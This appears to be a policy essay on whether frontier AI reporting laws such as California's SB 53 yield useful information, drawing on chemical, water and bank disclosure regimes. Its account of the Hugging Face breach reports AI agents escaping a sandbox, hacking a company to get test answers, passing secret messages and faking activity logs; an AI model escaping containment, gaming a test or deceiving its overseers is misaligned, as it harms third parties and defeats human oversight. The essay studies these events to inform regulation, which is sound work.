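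xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision on 18 November, and according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the court had not ruled by 28 November. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has taken California's side. It argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

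Nine days before that hearing, the same appeals court ruled on two Californian climate laws, and its reasoning may matter more for SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court found that the state can make a company report emissions from its own operations and from the energy it buys, because these are facts about its business. The court blocked a requirement to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, because they call for predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject within a framework set by the state. Neither ruling is final, because the court decided only which side was likely to win.

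This distinction would favour SB 53's incident reports, which mostly record what has already happened. The published safety frameworks also have a reasonable defence, because each company describes its own policy and chooses its own thresholds. The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments look hardest to defend, because they ask a developer to judge what its model might do. A legislature could reduce this problem by asking which tests a developer ran and what the results were. Guha and colleagues favour such results because users learn more from them than from a description of the training data.

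In the climate ruling, the court rejected the risk reports partly because California could regulate emissions directly. If judges reason the same way about AI, a state may find it easier to defend a binding safety standard than a duty to publish an opinion about safety, which would be awkward for opponents of regulation.

### Reasons not to look

A duty to report findings gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly. Suppose a large Californian developer suspects that its new model can help design a toxin. If a thorough test confirmed this, the developer would have to publish a summary of the result when it released the model. A superficial test would produce a more reassuring report. The Commerce Department's proposal had a similar weakness. It would have required companies to report the results of tests against misuse but not to run any, so a company that had run none would have had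 no results to submit.

SB 53 partly reduces this incentive to avoid testing. Because it exempts deception that a test was designed to provoke, a company can look for deception without creating an incident to report. Large developers must also follow the testing plans in their published frameworks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have no such plans, and their 15 days to report begin only when they discover an incident, so they can lawfully save money by not looking for one. The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as reporting, but that would be a heavier duty and would bring the law closer to a safety standard.

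Reports can also make their readers too trusting. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The Assembly committee noted that system cards vary so much in detail that some models can appear safer just because of how their developers describe them. SB 53 sets no standard for the contents of risk assessments, so it leaves much of that variation in place.

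Food labels are a familiar example. American regulators stopped testing random samples of food, and in 1994 government auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In experiments that Guha and colleagues describe, advisers who had revealed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable rejecting it. A laboratory that has published its model's dangers might feel freer to release it, though this is only an analogy.

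### Four kinds of rule, two years on

Guha and colleagues assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in 2024, before any American state had a frontier AI law in force. They thought each would face practical difficulties that policymakers often underestimated.

| Kind of rule | Main difficulties in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Officials may not know what to ask for or how to verify the answers | California requires it, but officials receive risk summaries without the test data |
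| Registration | The criteria may not track risk, and firms may evade them | New York will require large developers to file and renew a statement |
| Licensing | Standards are hard to define without knowing how people will use a model | Federal officials have influenced some releases under unpublished criteria |
| Auditing | Criteria are unsettled, auditors may lack independence and audits are expensive | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, and six companies have promised to hire auditors sooner |

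California has since worked around the lack of agreed technical standards by letting each developer write its own. This made the law feasible but limited what it requires.

The case for acting at all has also changed. In 2024, Guha and colleagues doubted that language models added much to the danger of biological weapons, and showed that Wikipedia offered pointers similar to those chatbots gave in a widely publicised experiment. They recommended considering controls on laboratories and raw materials instead. Their comparison is of little use for judging the risk of hacking, because a model can now do the hacking itself instead of repeating published information.

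### Does reporting help China?

The competition argument is that a rule which slows American developers helps their foreign rivals, who, as Koonin stresses, need not wait for America.

Whether this counts against a rule depends on how long the rule makes a developer wait. The best Chinese open-weight model is about 93 days behind the best closed models, so an approval process that delayed each release by 30 days would use up about a third of the closed models' lead in the market. A 12-day wait, like the one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, would use up about an eighth. The lead in the laboratory might shrink less, because a developer could keep using the model internally and training its successor.

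A reporting duty involves no such wait. SB 53 allows a developer to publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, and developers file incident reports after the event. The Commerce Department would have asked companies about training runs planned for the next six months but would not have required permission to start them. Several hundred hours of staff time could delay a release only if the same few engineers had to write the report and finish the model.

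Guha and colleagues point out that if a law demands much manual work for every new version of a model, a company will update less often and take longer to fix faults. SB 53 limits this risk by letting each developer decide which changes need a new report. A stricter definition of those changes would close part of the gap in oversight of internal models but increase the risk of delay.

Reports could also help rivals by revealing how a company builds its models. This objection is stronger against AB 2013, which covers training data, than against SB 53, which covers safety procedures and allows redactions. Confidential reports carry little of this risk unless someone steals them.

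In 2024 the Commerce Department used the competition argument to support reporting. It wanted to know how many American companies were developing advanced models, so that it could decide whether to stimulate more development. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable and secure enough for makers of military equipment to use. On this view, a government is less able to compete if it doesn't know what its own companies can build.

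## The argument that dual-use systems require disclosure

Supporters of reporting duties start from what governments don't know. Their argument, like the critics', has four premises:

1. Developers know things about their models' dangerous abilities that governments and the public do not.
2. Other people need that knowledge in order to prepare.
3. Developers will not reliably volunteer it.
4. A government can identify the few firms that have the strongest models.

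Supporters conclude that a government should require those firms to disclose what they know, even if others escape the duty. The reports must also do enough good to justify the burden, which is easier to show for a few hundred hours of paperwork than for a delay to every release. The argument doesn't depend on criminals or foreign laboratories filing reports, so a critic can't refute it by pointing out that they won't.

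### From visibility to "trust but verify"

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an influential early version of the argument. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to govern: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models can spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards. The group thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and wanted governments to set safety standards, gain "visibility" through registration and reports, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing. The regulator would use the reports to decide which standards to write and whom to check.

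A year later, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out what developers might report and who should read it.

| What developers would report | Who would receive it | What it would be for |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment: current and planned training runs, training methods, uses of the model | Government only | Anticipating new abilities and deciding which rules they call for |
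| Risks and harms: test results, dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses | Government, participating developers, independent experts | Further tests, warnings and checks on similar models |
| Mitigations: safeguards, monitoring and security, including cases where they failed | Government, participating developers, independent experts | Copying methods that work and avoiding those that failed |

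The division protects trade secrets, since rivals would learn about a model's dangers but not how its developer built it. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information overlap, because a technique for making a model safer may also make it more capable. They would share reports only with developers that contribute their own, which gives companies a selfish reason to take part.

They also wanted developers to report near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, already held more than 2,000 reports, but only of harm that had occurred. California's law partly shares this limitation, since a developer must report a stolen model only if somebody is killed or injured.

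Bommasani and colleagues, advising California in 2025, took no position on any bill. They found "systemic opacity" in the industry and recommended "trust but verify". Companies would describe their own systems, because they understand them best. Outside evaluators with legal protection, whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events would provide checks on what the companies said. SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification, because it kept the companies' own reports and some protection for whistleblowers but not the independent audits.

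### What developers know and who could use it

Developers' advantage in knowledge is greatest before release, because outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute can examine a model once it is on sale but cannot test one they have no access to. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) gives an example in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's internal models don't fit the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, but someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue for it.

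Sometimes the developer doesn't know about a model's dangerous abilities either. If such abilities can appear unexpectedly, as Anderljung and colleagues argue, a company may sell a model for months before anyone discovers them. If the company had to report only the dangers it knew about, its report would be honest but wrongly reassuring. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed that developers also be required to assess risks before release, let outsiders test the model, and repeat the assessment when new information appears.

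How much outsiders need to know depends on the danger. If a model can break into a common type of server, the manufacturer can fix the flaw. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, DNA synthesis companies can screen orders more carefully. Bommasani and colleagues add that agencies could use their existing powers to respond to some reported harms. But if a company reports that it might lose control of its own model, outsiders can do little except press it to stop, and a law that only requires reporting doesn't let the government force it to.

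### Early warning

The most direct answer to the worry about evasion is that the leading laboratories are ahead of everyone else, so their reports can warn of dangers from people who report nothing. In July, British testers found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If a leading developer reports that its new model can break into hospital software, hospitals can expect criminals to have a free model with the same ability within the year.

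For this purpose, a government only has to find the developers likely to reach a dangerous ability first. It can already name most of them, and six companies signed the White House accord in September. Writing a definition that includes their best models is harder. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models that take a very large amount of compute to train, but they warned that good data and new algorithms can produce equally strong models with less compute. California's threshold probably missed OpenAI's GPT-5, although nobody doubted that OpenAI was a leading developer.

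The value of a report also depends on when people would otherwise have learned of the danger. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that an internal model can break into a common hospital system. It reports the discovery on 16 March and releases the model on 1 May, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 October. Hospitals that hear about the report have 199 days to prepare. Without it, they might have learned of the danger from outside testers soon after the release, and would have had at most 153 days. In this example the report adds 46 days of warning, and the rest comes from the lag itself. The general rule is

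extra warning = time between discovery and release − time taken to report

Reporting gives more extra warning when outside testers are slow to notice the ability. It also gives more when developers keep their best models in-house for longer, which is a reason to include internal deployment in a reporting duty.

Current American laws make poor use of this opportunity. California doesn't count the discovery of a dangerous ability in testing as a critical safety incident, and the developer needn't publish its report until it releases the model. The state may learn of the ability earlier through the quarterly summaries of internal risk, but these are confidential and may arrive almost three months after the discovery. President Biden's order, which required developers to share the results of safety tests, came closer to providing early warning. So does the proposal by Kolt and colleagues, which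 lists evidence of dangerous abilities as reportable in its own right.

### When a warning fails

A warning about outsiders helps only while they lag behind the leading developer. That lag disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights. It could also shrink if open-weight developers began to improve their models faster. At twice their current pace, they would close the gap in three months instead of six. The lag is irrelevant if the leading developer's own AI agents do the damage, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

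Outsiders may also develop a dangerous ability with a different kind of system. Anderljung and colleagues describe researchers who used a specialised drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Reports on the next version of ChatGPT would not have revealed this danger. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left such narrow systems out of their definition of frontier AI and recommended separate rules for them.

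A timely warning helps only if someone acts on it. Kolt and colleagues want reports to go to officials who can keep secrets, understand technical evidence, respond with legal authority and judge impartially, and they expect governments to need time to build these abilities. A hospital won't learn from California's anonymised annual digest which software to repair. A detailed public warning could provide that information, but attackers would read it too. Epoch AI's test attack on Firefox, for example, started from the browser's published repairs.

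Defenders may need more time than they get. Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* quotes a statement in which Anthropic estimated that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months. An extra 46 days lets defenders start sooner on the systems whose failure would hurt the most people, though it is much less time than they may need.

### Mythos, a warning without a mandate

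Anthropic made that statement on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that the software industry would have time to prepare. The programmer Willison (2026) supported this decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling.

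Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing. Its partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and shared $100 million in credits for using the model. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) describes the arrangement as a departure from how companies had previously released closed models. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2 June 2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

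Federal policy changed over the same eight weeks. Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with American officials, some of whom began to talk about approving models before release. On the day Anthropic expanded the project, President Trump signed the order that set up voluntary testing.

The episode is good evidence that other people can use what developers know, since the partners found flaws and the government reconsidered its policy. It also counts against the claim that developers won't volunteer such knowledge. Anthropic held back a valuable product, which no American law required, and explained why.

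But Anthropic also decided who could use the model to act on the warning. A software company that was not among the first 50 partners knew that its products probably had undiscovered flaws, but couldn't use the model to find them. The warning was also good publicity. Masnick, who writes for the website Techdirt, placed the announcement somewhere between marketing hype and proper caution. Announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises how capable it is, so a developer has more reason to publish that kind of finding than to admit that its safeguards have failed.

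Anthropic was less open about why Mythos was so much better than earlier models. It credited human researchers, not help from AI. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it conceded that it was "least able to substantiate publicly" its most direct evidence for this, because the details were sensitive. A government trying to predict the next jump needs those details, even though people repairing a browser don't. Kolt and colleagues would have had Anthropic share them with officials in confidence.

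In June, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told the government about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newly released models. Masnick says this tip triggered the export controls that took Fable and Mythos out of public use. Other developers could see what may happen when officials learn of a weakness, so the government can rely less on them to report weaknesses voluntarily. A legal duty to report would not remove their fear of a ban, but it would also make it risky for them to stay silent.

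### METR's review of Anthropic

A developer has less to gain by revealing how quickly AI is taking over its own research. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic set the threshold itself and can change it. The table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to it since the previous report.

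In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was allowed to read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

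METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR published a much larger study on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, without payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

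Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a note at the start, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. The announcement came in a filing for a planned share sale, in which American law requires companies to warn investors of material risks. Anthropic might have announced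 it anyway, but its clearest public statement appeared in a document it had to file.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so the August report did not hide a known catastrophe. But the report made Anthropic sound more certain of being below the threshold than it was in private. Outsiders learned this only because the company let METR compare the two versions, which is roughly what Bommasani and colleagues meant by verification.

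One objection is that the public learned all this without a mandate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August report for including alarming information that Anthropic "did not have to disclose". For example, the company revealed that its filters against biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's staff also saw far more than Californian officials do, since SB 53 gives the state summaries without the test data. A company that gives such access voluntarily might give less if a statute set a minimum and its lawyers decided what to share beyond it.

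Anthropic does not always use its power to redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the METR review published in October but removed nothing. Google, Meta and OpenAI also joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside their companies. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluators found that redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where marked in the text.

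Developers sometimes volunteer unwelcome information, but this record supports the premise that they don't do so reliably. xAI was not in the pilot study. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that when Anthropic published evidence in September that people might be misusing its models to develop such weapons, it noted that no other company had publicly shared such evidence. The public can't tell whether the others had found nothing or had kept their findings private. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the rogue-agent incidents, 51 House Democrats had to ask the two companies for explanations by letter.

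Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for letting METR in, also wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full findings. In Britain, Liam Byrne, chairman of the House of Commons business committee, asked for the unredacted study, and Anthropic declined because the material was commercially sensitive. In a letter of 4 December, Byrne (2026) accepted that as a reason not to publish the study, but not to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December.

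Anthropic's worry about its rivals is a much better argument against publication than against confidential disclosure, if the recipient can keep the information secret. California already receives summaries of internal risk confidentially, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic gave the state its public estimate, its more doubtful private one, or neither.

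## Do reporting duties produce useful information?

A developer's report can be honest and on time but contain nothing officials can use. Governments have required reports from chemical plants, water suppliers and banks for decades, and researchers have measured how well some of those duties work. Their findings help in judging the AI laws, which are much newer.

### Chemical plants

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of how many pounds of each toxic chemical a factory releases. The law required factories to report their releases but did not limit them. It applied to manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds of it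 in some other way.

James Hamilton's 1995 paper *Pollution as News* found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Reported releases then fell by nearly half in about a decade, and supporters of disclosure often cite the inventory as a success.

Part of that fall occurred only in the reports. Plants are allowed to estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In a 2006 study of the inventory's accuracy, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the plants' figures with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's own air monitors, and found that large reported reductions did not always appear in the readings. They also tested the figures against Benford's law, which says that in many natural sets of numbers, about 30 per cent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. For lead and nitric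 acid, the monitor readings followed this pattern but the plants' reports did not, which suggests that some of the reported figures were inaccurate.

Reporting thresholds exaggerated the progress further. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 4,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,800. It no longer has to report, so the inventory shows a fall of 4,000 pounds when the real fall was 200. In *What Do We Really Know?*, a 2008 article based on Massachusetts data, Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline could have come from plants dropping below the threshold. A developer whose next model takes slightly less compute could likewise disappear from California's reports without becoming any safer.

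Researchers can't attribute all of the remaining decline to disclosure either, because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. They can't easily separate the two causes because nobody had collected comparable figures before the inventory began.

### Drinking water

The evidence from drinking water is stronger. Since 1999 American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report, while smaller ones could use other means, such as a newspaper. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). They estimated that the duty reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and their more severe violations, those affecting health, by 40 to 57 per cent.

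These suppliers already tested their water on a schedule set by regulators, and the state already knew about their violations. The new duty let customers see whether their supplier had broken a legal limit without interpreting chemical test results, and suppliers knew that customers would see it.

Suppliers could still manipulate the results. Under the bacteria rule of the time, a large supplier was in violation if more than 5 per cent of a month's samples tested positive. A supplier with three positive samples out of 40 was at 7.5 per cent. If it took 20 more samples and all were clean, the figure fell to 5 per cent and it was no longer in violation, though the water was the same. In *Sampling Out*, a 2009 study, Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead found that suppliers took extra samples in this way, especially those most likely to avoid a violation by doing so.

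### Banks

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury, and the bank may not tell the customer. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of them in the 2023 fiscal year. If an official spent ten minutes on each, reading them would take

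4.6 million × 10 minutes ≈ 770,000 hours

or a year's work for about 380 people. In practice, investigators search the reports by computer and read only some of them.

Whether the reports are worth the trouble depends on how one measures their use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that about 72 per cent had used reports from financial institutions in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members and found that a median of 4 per cent of their suspicious activity reports led to a follow-up inquiry. Both figures can be right, because an investigator may use a report without contacting the bank, or may find only one useful report in 25. Ronald Pol, a critic of the system, estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering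 policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. His estimate does not measure how much crime the reports deter, so it can't show whether they are worthwhile.

Előd Takáts explained the volume of reports in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, published in 2011. A bank that fails to report a money launderer risks a large fine, whereas an unnecessary report costs it little. It therefore reports anything doubtful, and officials can no longer tell which customers it really suspects. Takáts recommended reducing the fines and charging banks for each report. Raising the penalties in an AI law would improve reports only if developers could tell what they had to report.

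### What made the difference

Water suppliers had to run prescribed tests and compare the results with a legal limit, so customers could understand them. Factories had more freedom in choosing their figures, but investors and neighbours could still compare one plant with another. Banks report to readers who have strong legal powers but far too much to read.

SB 53 lacks most of the features that helped with water reporting. Developers choose their own tests, no law sets a threshold for when a result is too dangerous, and incident reports go confidentially to a single state office. SB 53 also avoids the banks' problem of too many reports, because very few events qualify. The most serious known loss of control over AI agents up to that time apparently did not qualify.

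### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents.

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. Its researchers had switched off the filters that block hacking in public versions and placed the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful unreleased model exploited an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. As far as anyone can tell, no human instructed them to do this. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped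 Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The five-day gap does not necessarily mean that OpenAI was hiding something. According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Reporting duties have a different weakness here, because a developer can't report what its monitoring has missed. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks.

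Outsiders pieced the story together over the next four months.

| What they learned | When | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | 16 July | The victim announced it |
| The agents were OpenAI's | 21 July | OpenAI volunteered it |
| About 700 agents had joined the attack, and agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Late August | METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated with OpenAI's permission |
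| OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May | Early September | The news agency Reuters reported it |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | November | Bonta revealed what OpenAI had told his office |

None of these facts is known to have come from a report under SB 53. The voluntary channels also had limits. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that OpenAI had restricted METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively it had responded. With these limits, the investigation did not cover what the company's managers knew in May.

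Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and none of the breakouts triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED's reporters had pointed out in July that silence from the remaining laboratories didn't prove that they had had no similar incidents.

### Why the law may not have required a report

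California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words, though only California's law was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena divide the definition into four categories. Three require actual harm, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

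In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone. They had cheated on a test and got around restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task. The faked logs, which METR and Redwood reported a month later, make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive.

The breach arguably also satisfies the condition about evaluations. OpenAI's researchers were testing how well the models could hack inside a closed environment, and were not trying to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. KQED's reporters instead read the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute better, because the exclusion depends on what behaviour the test was designed to elicit.

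Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. A model that is better at hacking could do more damage, but that can't be enough on its own, or every release would qualify. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far below 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. One could argue that hundreds of agents escaping together and attacking a stranger is what an early stage of a catastrophe would look like. The statute doesn't specify how much evidence of that kind is enough.

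The state has sided with the narrower reading. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He said this before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs. Such decisions are difficult because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, an official often needs the details of an incident to decide whether the developer had to report it, and the report is meant to supply those details.

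If the law had applied, the state might not have learned much from it. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 16 July, its report would have been due on 31 July, ten days after the company had made the breach public, and would have needed only the few basic facts California requires. An earlier report would have been more useful. If the law had covered escapes that hurt nobody, and OpenAI had recognised May's irregular activity as an escape, the state could have known by mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face's announcement.

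State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, believes that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The bill would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and its definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request, as happened here. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have raised much the same objection. The bill's annual audits might have made more difference than its definition of an incident.

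### A better incident report

Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever a developer learns something that should change the government's or the public's view of the risk. This would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. Developers would have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if it harmed nobody. Arnold and Llerena would also give an agency limited power to revise the list, since an event that is surprising now may be routine in a year.

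They want the reports to cover the facts that determine how worried people should be, such as how hard it was to escape the sandbox, whether the instructions put strong pressure on the agents to succeed at any cost, and whether something similar had happened before. An escape from a weak sandbox would suggest that OpenAI had been careless, while an escape from a strong one would be better evidence of the models' abilities. Because a statute cannot list every such question in advance, they would give officials investigative powers to ask more after a serious incident.

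A wider duty would cost more, so its proponents suggest ways to reduce the burden. A developer could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards. Less urgent events could be grouped into periodic reports. They would also have the law set a minimum standard for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid bad news by not looking for it.

A wider duty would be less likely to overwhelm officials with trivial reports in AI than in banking, because the numbers are much smaller. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies are large enough to have the law's full duties. If eight companies each reported 80 losses of control in a year, the state would receive 640 reports, or two or three every working day. A small team could read that many, although OpenAI's figure of 80 may not be annual and agents will probably become more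 numerous. Legislators would recreate the danger that Takáts described if they combined a vague definition with very large fines.

Arnold and Llerena also want officials to share what they receive with people who can act on it, including the federal government, close allies and vulnerable companies. They criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments, because these are the most likely to contain information that matters for national security. Their proposal would need strong protection for secrets, because a leaked report on how agents escaped a sandbox could help others do the same.

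Their best argument for a mandate is that voluntary reporting is unfair to companies that disclose failures, because they attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. OpenAI's experience supports this argument. On 3 August, less than two weeks after the disclosure, the Iowa Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that 15 states were demanding answers from the company. A laboratory with a similar incident that nobody else had noticed could conclude that it was better off not reporting it.

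### SB 53's first year

Before SB 53, reporting of serious incidents was informal. The largest laboratories had agreed to share information about some threats and vulnerabilities with each other, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found little about how the agreement worked and no incident-reporting framework at OpenAI. SB 53 replaced this with duties to report to the state and to the public, though so far outsiders can judge only the public reporting.

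Developers have published safety frameworks and model reports. Anthropic, for example, released a compliance framework for the new law in December 2025. Brookings asked whether such documents would gradually become boilerplate. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and concluded that it "merely provides disclosure of intent".

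The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denies this and says a disputed statement in the model's safety report merely clarified ambiguous wording in its safety framework. The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both documents, which is how disclosure is supposed to work. But before the state could fine OpenAI, it would have to establish what the company's promise meant.

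Letting developers write their own rules leads to such disputes. AEI considers this drawback acceptable because AI changes faster than detailed rules can be updated. The argument is reasonable for the choice of tests, which may be out of date in months. It is less persuasive for incident reports, since a duty to report a stolen model won't become obsolete when models improve.

No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That prediction has largely held. Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on 16 November.

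The title page of Bonta's complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and shared information with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

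The case suggests that published frameworks can support enforcement beyond SB 53's own fines. If a company publicly states how it contains its models, a prosecutor can compare the statement with what happened and bring a deception claim under ordinary law.

### Who reads the reports?

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes AI reports through a confidential channel described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so a company in Hugging Face's position could alert the state itself, although the same narrow definition applies.

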